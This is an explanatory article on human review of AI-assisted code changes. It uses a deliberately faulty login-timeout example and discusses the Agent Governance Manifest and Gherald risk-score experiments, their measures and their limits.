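# Reviewing AI-assisted code changes: risk labels, evidence and the limits of human checking

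## What a code reviewer is asked to check

In code review, someone other than the author examines an edit to a program, usually before the edit joins the shared code. *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness* (Yu, Cogo and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to 1976, when Fagan proposed a formal "code inspection" in which authors and reviewers met and went through the code line by line with a checklist. Most teams have since dropped the meeting, and reviewers now open the edit in a software tool when it suits them and type comments next to the lines.

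AI systems now write many of these edits. Some suggest code to a programmer, who then submits it. Others, called agents, edit files, run commands and submit the result themselves. In either case, a person usually has to decide whether the edit is safe to accept. It is unclear whether people are good at this, or which kinds of help make them better.

### From the author to the merge

A team keeps the shared copy of its program in a codebase. A proposed edit to it, submitted for review, is a change. (GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, uses the name "pull request", and engineers at Meta say "diff".)

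Google has published an account of how it reviews code. The author edits a private copy of the code and uploads a snapshot with a written description. The review tool compares the snapshot with the current codebase and displays the diff, which shows the lines that would be removed and those that would replace them. Automated checks can run at this point. Many are tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected answers. Reviewers then comment on particular lines and the author uploads a revised snapshot, and they repeat this as often as needed. Once satisfied, a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me", and the author may then merge it, which means committing it to the codebase.

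On GitHub, a reviewer finishes a review by choosing to comment, approve or request changes, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. A project's administrators can also require approval before merging, a requirement called a review gate.

At Google, the engineer who approves a change vouches that the code does what its author claims and that another engineer can understand it. Google also requires approval from whoever owns that part of the codebase and from someone trained in the style of the programming language, though one person often fills all three roles. Google considers it more important that the code remains understandable over the years than that it is correct when it is approved.

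### One small edit and four ways to judge its review

Suppose a web service signs every user out 12 hours after login. The team wants a stricter rule, under which a session ends after 30 minutes without activity or 12 hours after login, whichever comes first. An agent submits this change:

```diff
  def session_expired(session, now):
-     return now - session.started > TWELVE_HOURS
+     return (now - session.last_active > THIRTY_MINUTES
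+             and now - session.started > TWELVE_HOURS)
```

The change removes the line marked with a minus sign and adds the lines marked with plus signs. Its description is "Adds a 30-minute inactivity limit". The attached test report lists two tests, both of which passed. One checks that a 13-hour-old session that has been idle for 40 minutes counts as expired, and the other checks that a one-hour-old session that has been idle for five minutes does not. The change also carries the label "high risk" because the project's rules class all login code as high risk.

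The change is wrong because `and` should be `or`. As written, a session ends only when both limits have passed, so a user who walks away from a shared computer an hour after login stays signed in for most of the day. Worse, a user who keeps clicking is never signed out. The old code did not allow this, and the edit was meant to tighten the rule. The tests miss the error because in each one, either both limits have passed or neither has. A third test, with a session one hour old and idle for 40 minutes, would have failed.

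The same reviewer might have two more changes in the queue, a long rewording of the help pages and a new button that exports a report. There are at least four things the reviewer might get right.

A reviewer might repeat the risk label, for example by noting that an edit to the login code is high risk. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a separate result, which we call "label recovery" here. It shows that the project's rule reached the reviewer, but not that anyone read the code, since the reviewer could have copied the label.

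They might rank the three changes by risk and put the login edit on top, which decides where the careful reading goes. They might find the defect, which means pointing at the `and` and explaining what goes wrong. And they might make the right merge decision, which here is to keep this version out. These come apart easily:

| What the reviewer does | Repeats the label | Ranks the edit first | Finds the defect | Decides rightly |
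|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes "high risk", reads the test report, approves | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Leaves the short edit until last, then spots the `and` and requests changes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spots the `and`, approves anyway, plans to fix it next week | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Requests changes over a variable name | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for now |

The reviewer who objected to the variable name will probably approve the next version, with the `and` still in it.

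A bad ranking can also cause a reviewer to miss a defect. Yu and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has three reviews waiting and assumes that the biggest patches are the most dangerous. She skims a ten-line bug fix from Bob, a junior colleague, and approves it. But Bob has never edited that file, which has a long history of bugs, and his fix introduces a new one.

A reviewer can also make the wrong decision by rejecting a good change. If the agent had written `or`, the reviewer should have approved the change. A reviewer who rejects everything an agent submits would make no mistakes in an experiment that uses only defective changes, so such an experiment cannot distinguish a careful reviewer from one who is merely suspicious.

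### How researchers count these things

Precision and recall apply to any tool or person that flags changes. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are defective, and recall is the share of defective changes that are flagged. If 10 of 100 changes are defective and a tool flags 20 changes, 8 of them defective, its precision is 8 of 20, or 40%, and its recall is 8 of 10, or 80%. Flagging all 100 would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 10%, and people soon stop reading warnings that are so often wrong. Yu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which developers disregarded between 35% and 91% of the warnings from tools that scan code for known error patterns.

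Risk awareness is Yu and colleagues' term for how closely a reviewer's ranking of changes matches the changes' later defect record. The score is the share of pairs that the reviewer puts in the right order. If the record ranks a login edit worst, an export button next and help pages last, a reviewer who swaps the last two gets two of the three pairs right and scores 0.67. Random ordering would score 0.5 on average, so 0.67 is not far above chance. The record ranks changes by defect density, the number of defects relative to the size of the change, so two changes with one defect each can rank far apart. The harm a defect does doesn't affect the ranking.

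Review effectiveness is the share of the known defects in a change, or a set of changes, that a reviewer finds. A reviewer who finds one of four known defects has an effectiveness of 25%. The measure doesn't count defects that were unknown before the review. Yu and colleagues treated two of their seven experimental changes as free of defects because nobody had yet found any, so a reviewer who discovered a real bug in one of those would have received no credit for it.

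### What review found before AI wrote much of the code

People most often say they review code to find bugs. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, observed and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing among 44% of the managers and 44% of the programmers, but only 78 of the comments (14%) concerned a defect. Another 165 (29%) suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines. Of the comments on defects, 65 concerned logical slips such as a wrong expression in a condition, the kind of mistake in the login edit, and five concerned security.

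Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap to how well reviewers understand the change. Surveyed programmers rated finding defects as the aim that requires the most understanding, and 91% said that unfamiliar files take them longer to review. Some interviewees said they look only for obvious bugs outside their own part of the codebase. When the description did not help, reviewers tried running the code or wrote to the author, and 20% to 40% of the time they talked to the author in person.

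Comments are an imperfect record, because authors can ignore them. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) therefore compared the code that authors first submitted with the code that the project accepted. Of more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review every change, they found only two that did: ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules. They classified over 1,400 edits made during review in these two projects, in samples of 892, 361 and 216.

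About three quarters of the edits made the code easier to maintain without affecting what it did, and about one quarter changed its behaviour. The share of maintenance edits ranged from 69% in GROMACS to 81% in the largest ConQAT sample. These figures may overstate how well review catches bugs, because Beller and colleagues counted ambiguous edits as functional. Authors and reviewers discarded between 7% and 35% of review comments, and 10% to 22% of the edits were not prompted by a comment. ConQAT developers said that almost all such edits in their project were fixes the author had decided to make unasked.

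The 14% and the 25% describe only what the reviews produced, and neither team knew how many defects the code contained beforehand. A low share of comments on defects could mean that reviewers missed many defects or that the code had few. Measuring how well review works requires an experiment in which the researcher already knows where the defects are.

### When the author has not thought it through

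Asking the author about a change helps only if the author knows the answer. The person who submits an AI-assisted change (one that an AI system wrote in whole or in part) may never have reasoned through the code.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well 35 students, academics and professional developers could find errors in code they had written with and without AI. Each participant solved one short Java task by hand and another with an AI chat assistant. The experimenter then planted errors in both pieces of code, such as a reversed condition or a number off by one. Participants found 11% more of the errors and worked 20% faster in the code they had written by hand than in the AI-assisted code. These differences are modest, and each task involved only a single method that was still fresh in participants' minds. Participants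 who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

The gap looks larger when an agent does the editing. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small browser game. Some worked with an agent that edited their files directly, the others with a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. The agent's users produced more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their own code. The agent presented its edits as diffs to accept or reject, with a summary of what it had done, so these students were in effect reviewing code throughout. Those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. The participants were all students, and the model was GPT-4.1, which is now old. A stronger model would presumably leave fewer mistakes to find, but it is hard to see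 why people would learn more from accepting its diffs.

Professional developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described knowingly shipping generated code that worked and putting off understanding it, a habit the study calls "comprehension debt".

Code changes also take less effort to produce than they used to. Gao and colleagues define a "generation-verification asymmetry", in which the effort of producing a contribution falls faster than the effort of establishing that it is correct, safe and maintainable. An agent can produce the login edit in moments, but working out what happens to a session that is one hour old and has been idle for 40 minutes takes as long as it did before. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) considers who has to do this work, since a contributor who saves an hour of writing may hand a volunteer an hour of reading. *Beyond Code Generation*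 (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers in which agents raised coding activity by 180% and releases by 30%.

One response is to stop using human reviewers. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now meet every goal of review more cheaply, and that having humans inspect AI-written code only appears to provide assurance. The Microsoft and open-source figures partly support this, because human reviewers were never as good at catching defects as people assumed. But an approval at Google also means that a second engineer has understood the code, which an agent's approval cannot provide.

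*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes that the engineer review only a short formal specification, not the code. The agent would supply a mathematical proof that its code meets the specification, and a small trusted program would verify the proof. For the login edit, the specification might be a single line stating that a session ends after 30 idle minutes or 12 hours in total. Code with the faulty `and` would not meet that specification, so the agent could not produce a valid proof for it. Somebody would still have to notice if the specification itself had `and` where it needed `or`.

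## Project risk rules and evidence packages: the Agent Governance Manifest experiment

Maintainers, who have the authority to merge changes, usually know which parts of a project's code are dangerous to change, but new contributors and their agents may not. Gao and colleagues propose that maintainers record this knowledge in the project itself, along with the evidence they expect at each level of risk. Agents could then prepare that evidence before review begins.

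This set of rules is called the Agent Governance Manifest. In the experiment, 97% of reviews based on the manifest gave the project's risk level correctly, compared with 41% of reviews without it. Most of this difference arose because only the materials with the manifest contained the answer.

### What the manifest contains

The manifest is stored in the project's repository, alongside its code and documents, in a readable version for people and a structured version for software. Both versions divide the codebase into risk zones. In the prototype, documentation is low risk, tests and ordinary configuration are medium risk, and the core application logic is high risk. The critical zone covers login code, security settings, files listing the outside software the project relies on, and workflow definitions. Workflow definitions are scripts that run automatically when someone submits or merges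 code, often with access to the project's credentials. Each project would define its own zones.

Contributors must provide more evidence for changes in riskier zones. This evidence package can include a report on the change, the test commands and their results, a link to the issue behind the change, a record of AI involvement, known limitations, and a statement of what is missing. For high-risk and critical changes, a project can also require contributor confirmation, in which a person declares that they have inspected the evidence and accept responsibility for it. The package does not include the contributor's prompts or the agent's private reasoning.

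For maintainers, software turns the package into a review packet. The packet contains a risk summary and a missing-evidence report, which lists absent files, missing fields and placeholder text. It also gives the review gate's state, which is "pass", "needs evidence" or "blocked". The prototype does all this with fixed scripts and does not call a language model. An early version accepted skeleton packages, so Gao and colleagues added a check that rejects placeholders.

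A "pass" means only that the paperwork is in order. A maintainer still decides whether to merge.

### The login edit, from draft to decision

The faulty login edit in the previous section used `and` instead of `or`. The example project classed login code as high risk, but it would be critical under the prototype's zones.

The agent edits the function, looks up the file in the manifest and finds it in the critical zone. It then drafts a package that lists the changed file, summarises the change as a 30-minute inactivity limit, records the test command and the two passes, and notes that an agent wrote the code. It leaves the confirmation field pending and stops.

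The contributor now reads the draft, corrects any errors they see and confirms it. The agent then writes the final package, where it must mark the maintainer's review as pending. A script checks that every required item is there. If the test report had contained only template text, the gate would not have passed. Here the package is complete, so the change goes to a human to decide.

The maintainer opens a packet that describes a critical change with passing tests, a responsible human and nothing missing. They can merge the change, ask for a revision, reject it or escalate it.

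The `and` is still there, although everything in the package is true and both tests passed. The rules require test results, which the package supplies, but no rule requires the third test that would have exposed the error. The maintainer has to think of that test. With the package, they don't have to ask whether anyone ran the tests, but the defect is no easier to see.

Many reviewers seem to be aware of this problem. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about what they need before approving a change. For AI-written changes, 55.2% said that their own reasoning through the critical cases would be sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. They put less weight on test coverage. Reasoning through the critical cases would expose the `and`, but people may review less carefully than they say they do in a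 questionnaire.

Rahman and colleagues also recommend that review tools separate the claims an agent has generated from the evidence a person has validated. The manifest does this only coarsely, because the agent drafts the whole package and a single confirmation covers all of it.

### Whether contributors can prepare the packages

Gao and colleagues tested the contributor's half of the process with 15 people who did not take part in the reviewer experiment. Each completed three tasks with an agent: a low-risk documentation change, a high-risk change to the validation in a parser (code that reads structured input), and a critical change to an automated workflow. Each of the 45 tasks had a draft package and a final one.

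All 45 final packages correctly recorded the risk label, the gate status, the need for a maintainer's review and the contributor's confirmation. Of these, 41 also met the strict format rules. Two of the other four lacked separate fields for the test command and its result, and two omitted a field stating whether a gate was required. Participants rated the process an average of 5.96 on a scale from 1 to 7, across questions about ease, clarity, agent support, manageability and acceptability. Their main complaint was the initial effort of understanding the manifest.

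So agents can fill in the forms, but the value of the human confirmation is much less clear. The only fields that changed between draft and final version in any of the 45 tasks were the package's stage and the confirmation itself, so nobody corrected any evidence. The core states were already right, which left little of importance to fix, but the four format errors must also have been in the drafts, and contributors confirmed those packages without fixing them. An experiment with errors planted in the drafts would show whether contributors check what they confirm. There is some reason to doubt that they do, since some students in the browser-game study accepted their agent's edits automatically.

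### Fifteen reviewers and two sets of materials

The 15 people in the reviewer experiment included eight students (five of them doctoral), three commercial software professionals and one member of an open-source project organisation. They had programmed for 8.2 years on average, and all used AI coding tools frequently or intensively. Seven had little or no experience of code review.

Each participant reviewed the same five changes, alternating between ordinary materials and materials based on the manifest. The ordinary set contained a task description, the diff, the contributor's description, test output and notes on the limits of the task. The manifest set contained all of this plus a risk summary, an index of the evidence, a missing-evidence report, any required confirmation and a review packet. Gao and colleagues rotated the order of the tasks so that each one appeared equally often in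 each position. This produced 75 reviews, 37 from ordinary materials and 38 from manifest materials.

Coders then checked each review for, among other things, label recovery, counting only an exact match with the project's label:

| Change under review | Project's label | Exact label, ordinary materials | Exact label, manifest materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Low | 7 of 7 | 8 of 8 |
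| Tests or configuration | Medium | 3 of 8 | 7 of 7 |
| Core logic | High | 3 of 7 | 8 of 8 |
| Login code or dependencies | Critical | 2 of 8 | 7 of 7 |
| Workflow with placeholder evidence | Critical | 0 of 7 | 7 of 8 |
| All changes | | 15 of 37 | 37 of 38 |

The difference is 56.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 42.1 to 71.8 points. Gao and colleagues calculated this interval by resampling whole participants, because each person's five reviews are not independent of one another. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference, even with only 15 participants. Thirteen did better with the manifest materials, and the other two made no mistakes with either set.

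In the one miss with manifest materials, the review correctly placed the workflow file in the critical zone but recommended a final label of "high". It still reported that the evidence was invalid and the gate blocked.

Participants also rated the manifest materials much higher for supporting their review, at an average of 6.14 out of 7 against 3.27 for ordinary materials. All 15 gave the manifest set the higher average. Some of this difference was inevitable, because several of the 11 questions concerned things that only the manifest set displayed in a structured form, such as the state of the gate or who had taken responsibility. Participants could also see which set was richer.

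The most interesting rating, for how well the materials helped participants understand and review the change, rose from 3.06 to 6.04. Nobody tested whether they understood the changes better, and a tidy summary can make people feel that they understand code when they don't. If their understanding did improve that much, they might well find more defects.

### What a correct label shows

The project's rules determined the correct risk label. The manifest materials included those rules and a summary that applied them to the change. The ordinary materials included neither, so reviewers who used them had to guess how the project classifies its files. A reviewer who labels a small configuration edit "low risk" when the correct label is "medium" has not necessarily misjudged the danger, because another project's rules might classify the same edit as low risk.

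All 22 wrong labels from ordinary materials were too low, 11 of them by at least two levels. Nobody rated the critical workflow change as critical without the manifest. Many of these reviews contained sensible technical comments but treated the change as routine. This is evidence that reviewers often won't notice for themselves when a change deserves extra care. I think this is the best argument for writing the rules down, and it doesn't depend on the manifest's format.

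A project doesn't need a reviewer to recover the label, because the prototype includes a script that takes a file's path and returns its risk level. If the purpose is to send critical changes to a senior maintainer, the script can do that before anyone opens the diff. Showing reviewers the label is useful only if it changes how they read, and the experiment didn't measure how anyone read.

It's also unclear whether the participants or their AI agents did the reading. Each participant worked with an agent of their choice, such as Codex or Kilo Code, and the coders scored the review that the pair produced. Gao and colleagues report that the reviews with manifest materials generally took a single initial prompt, and they present this as a sign that the process is convenient. I agree that it is, but it also means that a participant could have asked the agent for a review, and the agent could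 have copied the label from the risk summary. In that case, the 37 correct labels would mainly show that a language model can find a fact in its input.

A third set of reviews, using the ordinary materials plus a one-page list of the risk zones, would have shown whether the evidence packages add anything beyond the list. I suspect the list alone would remove most of the difference in labels.

Because the labels depend on location, correcting a typo in a comment in the login file and replacing `or` with `and` in that file both start out as critical. The prototype can raise the level based on a change's content, but a reviewer who sees "critical" on every edit to a file will learn little about which edit to worry about. The zones also wouldn't show that Bob, the junior colleague in the earlier example, had never worked on the file he was fixing. Risk scores learned from a project's history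 can account for such facts.

### Why placeholder evidence is a harder test

The fifth task changed a critical workflow file, and its evidence package contained placeholder material instead of evidence. To label the change correctly, a reviewer has to match a file path to a rule, but to notice the placeholder, they have to open the evidence and check whether it supports the claim it accompanies. A report can have the right title and be in the right folder but contain nothing. Checking the evidence is much closer to looking for a defect, since both involve finding something that looks finished but isn't.

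The coders found evidence harder to judge too. When a second person independently scored 20 of the reviews, the two coders agreed on every risk label and gate state, but disagreed twice on whether the required evidence was in order and twice on whether the technical evidence was sufficient.

Gao and colleagues state that the manifest materials improved the recognition of missing evidence. Their supplement gives these counts:

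| What the review reported | Ordinary materials (37) | Manifest materials (38) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | "Not applicable / not observable" in all 37 | Yes 9, no 28, not observable 1 |
| Placeholder evidence | "Not applicable / not observable" in all 37 | Yes 9, no 27, not observable 2 |

These counts can't support a comparison because the ordinary materials contained no structured package, so there was no list of required items from which something could be missing. A score of "not observable" therefore doesn't mean that a reviewer failed to notice something. The counts show only that reviewers could report on an evidence package when they had one.

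Even the nine positive reports are hard to interpret. Only eight of the reviews with manifest materials were of the placeholder task, so at least one report of placeholder evidence came from another task, and it's impossible to tell from the counts whether it was correct. More importantly, the materials included a missing-evidence report, which is meant to list such gaps. A reviewer, or the reviewer's agent, could repeat what it listed without opening the evidence.

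A fair test would give both groups the same package with the same hollow test report, but show the missing-evidence report to only one group. A harder test would use evidence that is filled in but worthless, such as a log of passing tests that never run the changed file. A script that searches for empty fields and template text would accept that log. Agents can easily write fluent reports, so I expect this kind of evidence to be a bigger problem in practice than blank forms.

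### From labels to defects

Gao and colleagues did not plant bugs in the code or count the defects reviewers found, so the reviewer experiment doesn't measure how effective the reviewers were, with or without the manifest. It doesn't measure risk awareness either, because participants labelled changes one at a time and never ranked them.

The overall "governance state", the closest measure to a merge decision, barely differed between the two sets of materials. The supplement scores it as correct in 36 of the 37 reviews from ordinary materials and in all 38 from manifest materials. It counts one unsafe final judgment among the 37. These results are hard to interpret because the coders also recorded the state of the gate as not observable in all 37 of those reviews. But they don't show that wrong labels led to bad decisions. Most reviewers who underrated the risk apparently still reached an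 acceptable final judgment.

The manifest could help or hurt the search for defects. A maintainer who no longer has to chase missing test results has more time to read the code, and the word "critical" might make them read it slowly. But a complete package with a passed gate could reassure them into skimming the three lines that matter. To find out which effect is larger, someone would have to give reviewers a mix of sound and defective changes, including some, like the login edit, whose packages are complete and honest. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* leaves the question of which evidence improves the review of AI-written changes to future research.

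Gao and colleagues describe the experiment as a controlled test of a mechanism and say that their participants do not represent open-source maintainers in general. The tasks were not live contributions, and the study did not measure adoption, maintainers' workload or how maintainable the resulting code would be. Participants used different agents, so the results cannot be credited to any one model or interface. The researchers leave review quality, among other questions, to field trials, and suggest testing the risk summaries, evidence indexes and other components separately.

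They also warn that the manifest could become a burden if its requirements are too broad or vague. Ten of the 15 reviewers asked for something simpler, and one wanted a display like a medical test report, with the required values next to the actual ones. The manifest also doesn't protect a project from a contributor who fabricates evidence. Gao and colleagues point to stronger controls for that, such as signed records and checks that the project runs itself.

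### What projects do now

A field trial would be a large step for most projects. Gao and colleagues audited 50 GitHub repositories as they stood in June 2026. Nearly all had ordinary quality controls, such as testing requirements or test evidence (98%) and automated checks (96%). Instructions for AI agents appeared in 58%, but these mostly explained how to build and test the code. Half of the repositories had at least one rule or prompt about AI contributions, usually about disclosing AI use. Only 10% had any cue for classifying a contribution by risk, and 4% had requests for particular evidence for AI-assisted or high-risk changes. None had a full system coordinating risk classes, evidence, human accountability and review gates.

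The 10% depends heavily on what counts. An earlier, broader count that included any risk-sensitive language about review gave 38%. A second coder then rechecked 15 of the repositories and often disagreed with the first about what qualified as a rule for AI contributions, so the team adopted narrower categories and recoded all 50. The figure of zero also depends on the definition, because a full arrangement needs the same four functions that the manifest provides. The audit therefore shows that none of the projects had built something like the manifest, but they may still manage risk by other means. For instance, 40% had a file that assigns owners to parts of the code and directs changes to them for review.

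The 50 repositories are not a random sample either, because the team deliberately included projects where AI contributions seemed likely or mistakes would have serious consequences. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories that met their criteria and found AI contribution policies in 245, or about 12%. They then added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281.

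Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-assisted code, 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the code, and 43.4% hold the human contributor accountable. Many projects therefore already have something like contributor confirmation, but as a sentence in a document and not as a field that a script can check. Hora and colleagues did not classify the policies by whether they set risk levels, so their larger sample can't confirm the 10%. The rules are also very new. Of the 92 dedicated policy files whose history the researchers traced, 84 dated from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half of the files.

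Nobody knows how many changes such rules would apply to. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, 1,945 of 23,237 pull requests (8.4%) carried a visible sign of AI involvement, such as a line crediting a coding agent. One database project, ClickHouse, accounted for 342 of these, and without it the share falls to 7.0%. The true share is probably higher, because contributors can use AI privately or delete the credit line. A rule that applies only to declared AI use would miss these undeclared changes. The manifest largely avoids this problem by tying the required evidence to the part of the code that a change touches, so a maintainer can ask for a proper test report on a login edit without finding out who or what wrote it.

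## Risk scores from project history: the Gherald experiment

The Agent Governance Manifest gives every edit to the login file the same label. A project's records can distinguish these edits further, because they show which files have needed the most repairs and who has worked on them before. Yu and colleagues built Gherald, a tool that shows reviewers this history, and tested it with 48 people. Those who had the tool ranked changes by risk more accurately and found more of the known defects, but they still missed 70% of the defects on average.

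### Predicting defects one change at a time

Early defect prediction models predicted which files or packages were risky. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* points out that developers must then search a large file for the part that needs attention. "Just-in-time" defect prediction instead scores each change when a developer submits it, so there is less code to inspect and the developer still remembers writing it.

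To train such a model, researchers need past changes labelled as defective or sound. They commonly get the labels from SZZ, an algorithm named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. It takes a bug fix and finds the earlier changes that last touched the lines the fix altered. If a developer repairs the login edit by replacing `and` with `or`, SZZ traces that line back to the agent's change and labels the change defective.

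These labels are noisy. A fix may also tidy some innocent lines, and SZZ then wrongly attributes the bug to whoever wrote them. A buggy change also counts as sound until someone reports the bug. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites a finding that switching the method used to compute diffs changes SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of bug fixes. Yu and colleagues began with 590 supposedly defective changes in one project and kept 261 after filtering out doubtful cases and outliers. The changes they dropped included some made after the bug they had supposedly caused was reported.

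The model then learns which features tend to accompany the "defective" label. According to *KG-Commit* (2026), the standard features are the size of the change, how widely it is spread across the codebase, its history, and the author's experience.

### Why Yu and colleagues rejected JITLine

Yu and colleagues first considered an existing predictor, JITLine, which they describe as the most accurate available. It combines features like these with the words that appear in the changed code. They retrained it on recent data from Qt Base, part of a toolkit for building applications, and Apache Commons Lang, a library of helper functions for the Java language:

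| Project | Changes | Defective | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qt | 57,784 | 12,146 (21%) | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Apache | 6,839 | 590 (9%) | 0.30 | 0.12 |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.17 and 0.12 as the precision. They are the recall values, and the other measures in the paper's table only work out that way.)

To see what the Qt figures would mean for a reviewer, take 1,000 changes of which 210 are defective. With a recall of 0.17, JITLine catches about 36 of the 210. With a precision of 0.49, it must flag about 73 changes to do so:

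| | Defective | Sound | Total | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 37 | 73 | 49% |
| Not flagged | 174 | 753 | 927 | 19% |
| All changes | 210 | 790 | 1,000 | 21% |

A flag more than doubles the chance that a change is defective, but the lack of a flag lowers that chance only from 21% to 19%. A team that treated unflagged changes as safe and skimmed them would be skimming 174 of the 210 defective changes.

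This is an illustration, not a result from the paper. It applies the defect rate of the whole Qt dataset to scores from the test set, where the reported false alarm rate suggests that closer to 15% of changes were defective. At that rate, an unflagged change would have a 13% chance of being defective, so the conclusion is the same.

Yu and colleagues objected mainly to the false alarms. They cite earlier work that puts the limit for tools used in code review at 10% false positives. They evidently mean the share of warnings that are wrong, which was 51% for Qt and 70% for Apache. (If "false positive rate" meant the share of sound changes that get flagged, JITLine would pass easily, at 3% and 1%.)

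JITLine is better at ranking changes than at flagging them. Given a random pair of changes, one defective and one sound, it scores the defective one higher about 75% of the time for Qt and 82% for Apache, compared with 50% for guessing. That might be good enough to order a review queue. *CCT5* (2023) lists a similar figure of 80% for JITLine from a separate evaluation, and an equally poor combined score for precision and recall, so Yu and colleagues probably weren't just unlucky with their data.

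They also rejected JITLine because it can't explain its predictions well. A reviewer who learns only that a change is risky doesn't know what to check. Models of this kind also rely heavily on the size of a change, which wouldn't have helped in an experiment that used only small changes. JITLine also doesn't follow the logic of the code, because it treats code as a "bag of words" and considers which words appear but not their order. The faulty login edit differs from the correct version by one word, so the two would probably get very similar scores.

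### How Gherald scores a change

Gherald gives a change three scores, one for its author, one for the files it touches and one for the methods it touches. A method is a named block of code, like `session_expired` in the login edit. The tool doesn't analyse the new code, so the login edit would get the same scores with `and` as with `or`. A reviewer learns from the scores where to be careful but still has to work out what is wrong.

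The author score is:

author risk = 1 − (project experience + recent activity + file expertise) / 3

Each of the three inputs is measured relative to the highest value for any author in the previous six months. Project experience is based on how many changes the author has submitted, and file expertise on their share of the past changes to the files in question. Recent activity counts past changes but gives less weight to older ones. A change made today counts as 1, a one-year-old change as 1/2 and a three-year-old change as 1/4.

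Suppose Bob, the junior developer from the earlier example, has 0.1 for project experience, 0.2 for recent activity and 0 for file expertise. His risk score is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.9. A long-standing maintainer with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 would score 0.2.

The file score is:

file risk = log(RecCng + 2) × (RecBug + 1) / (RecCng − RecBug + 1)

RecCng is the number of past changes to the file, and RecBug is the number of past bugs in it. Both are weighted by age in the same way. The fraction compares the file's bugs with its trouble-free changes. The logarithm raises the score of files that change often, because a reviewer has more history to keep track of.

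Take two files that each have a RecCng of 10. The login file has a RecBug of 4 and the export file has a RecBug of 0. With natural logarithms, their scores are:

- Login file: log(12) × 5/7 = 2.48 × 0.71 = 1.77
- Export file: log(12) × 1/11 = 2.48 × 0.09 = 0.23

The login file scores nearly eight times as high, whatever the base of the logarithm. A new file with no history would score log(2) × 1/1 = 0.69, which falls between the two and seems sensible for a file that nobody knows much about yet.

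If a change touches several files, Gherald averages their scores and divides the average by the highest score of the previous six months. The averaging could hide a dangerous edit. A change to the login file and nine files like the export file would average 0.38, about a fifth of the score for the login file alone, although the login code is just as easy to break in both cases. Yu and colleagues devised these formulas because they found nothing suitable in the literature. They did not report how well the scores predict defects across a whole project.

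### What the 48 reviewers did

The experiment used seven real changes to Apache Commons Lang. Each modified at most 200 lines and ten files, and could be understood without reading other code. Five contained known defects, and the other two, which the researchers called "neutral", had none. Each participant got two defective changes and one neutral one.

Twenty-six participants had Gherald and 22 did not, and the researchers matched the two groups on experience. Participants first ranked their three changes by risk. Yu and colleagues scored each ranking by the share of pairs in the right order, a measure based on the Kendall distance. Participants then reviewed the changes one at a time and wrote down any functional defects they suspected, without knowing how many defects the changes contained.

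| Measure | With Gherald: mean (median) | Without: mean (median) | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk awareness | 0.77 (1.0) | 0.53 (0.67) | 0.012 | 0.36, "medium" |
| Review effectiveness | 30% (17%) | 12% (0%) | 0.03 | 0.27, "small" |
| Known defects found per hour | 1.38 (0.69) | 0.71 (0) | 0.0503 | Not significant |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer with Gherald outscores a randomly chosen reviewer without it, minus the chance of the reverse.

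Without Gherald, people ranked the changes barely better than chance (0.5). The tool clearly helped, but the researchers had picked changes whose defect density agreed with Gherald's assessment, so participants could do well by copying its order. The result is therefore closer to a measure of how well people recovered the tool's labels than it first appears. One participant in the Gherald group got every pair the wrong way round, and later said they had ranked the changes without looking at the tool.

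Yu and colleagues say they made this choice because they wanted to know whether an accurate signal helps reviewers. They left the effect of a noisy signal to later work, although a team that installed such a tool would get a noisy signal.

### Whether better ranking led to more defects found

The gain in review effectiveness is more interesting because Gherald didn't show reviewers what the defects were. With the tool, 13 of 26 reviewers found at least one known defect, compared with 5 of 22 without it.

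This result is fragile. Yu and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect only an improvement. A two-tailed test, which can also detect harm, would roughly double the p-value to 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Harm is plausible because a low score could reassure a reviewer into skimming a defective change. The sample was also less than half of the 106 people the researchers had aimed for. Of the 161 who signed up, 90 finished, and the researchers excluded 42 of those for reasons such as skipped tasks, superficial reviews or unusual completion times.

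Effectiveness also ignores false reports. If a high risk score makes reviewers write down every suspicion, they will report more of the known defects, but code authors will also have to investigate more bugs that don't exist. The experiment can't distinguish this effect from more careful reading, and it didn't include a merge decision.

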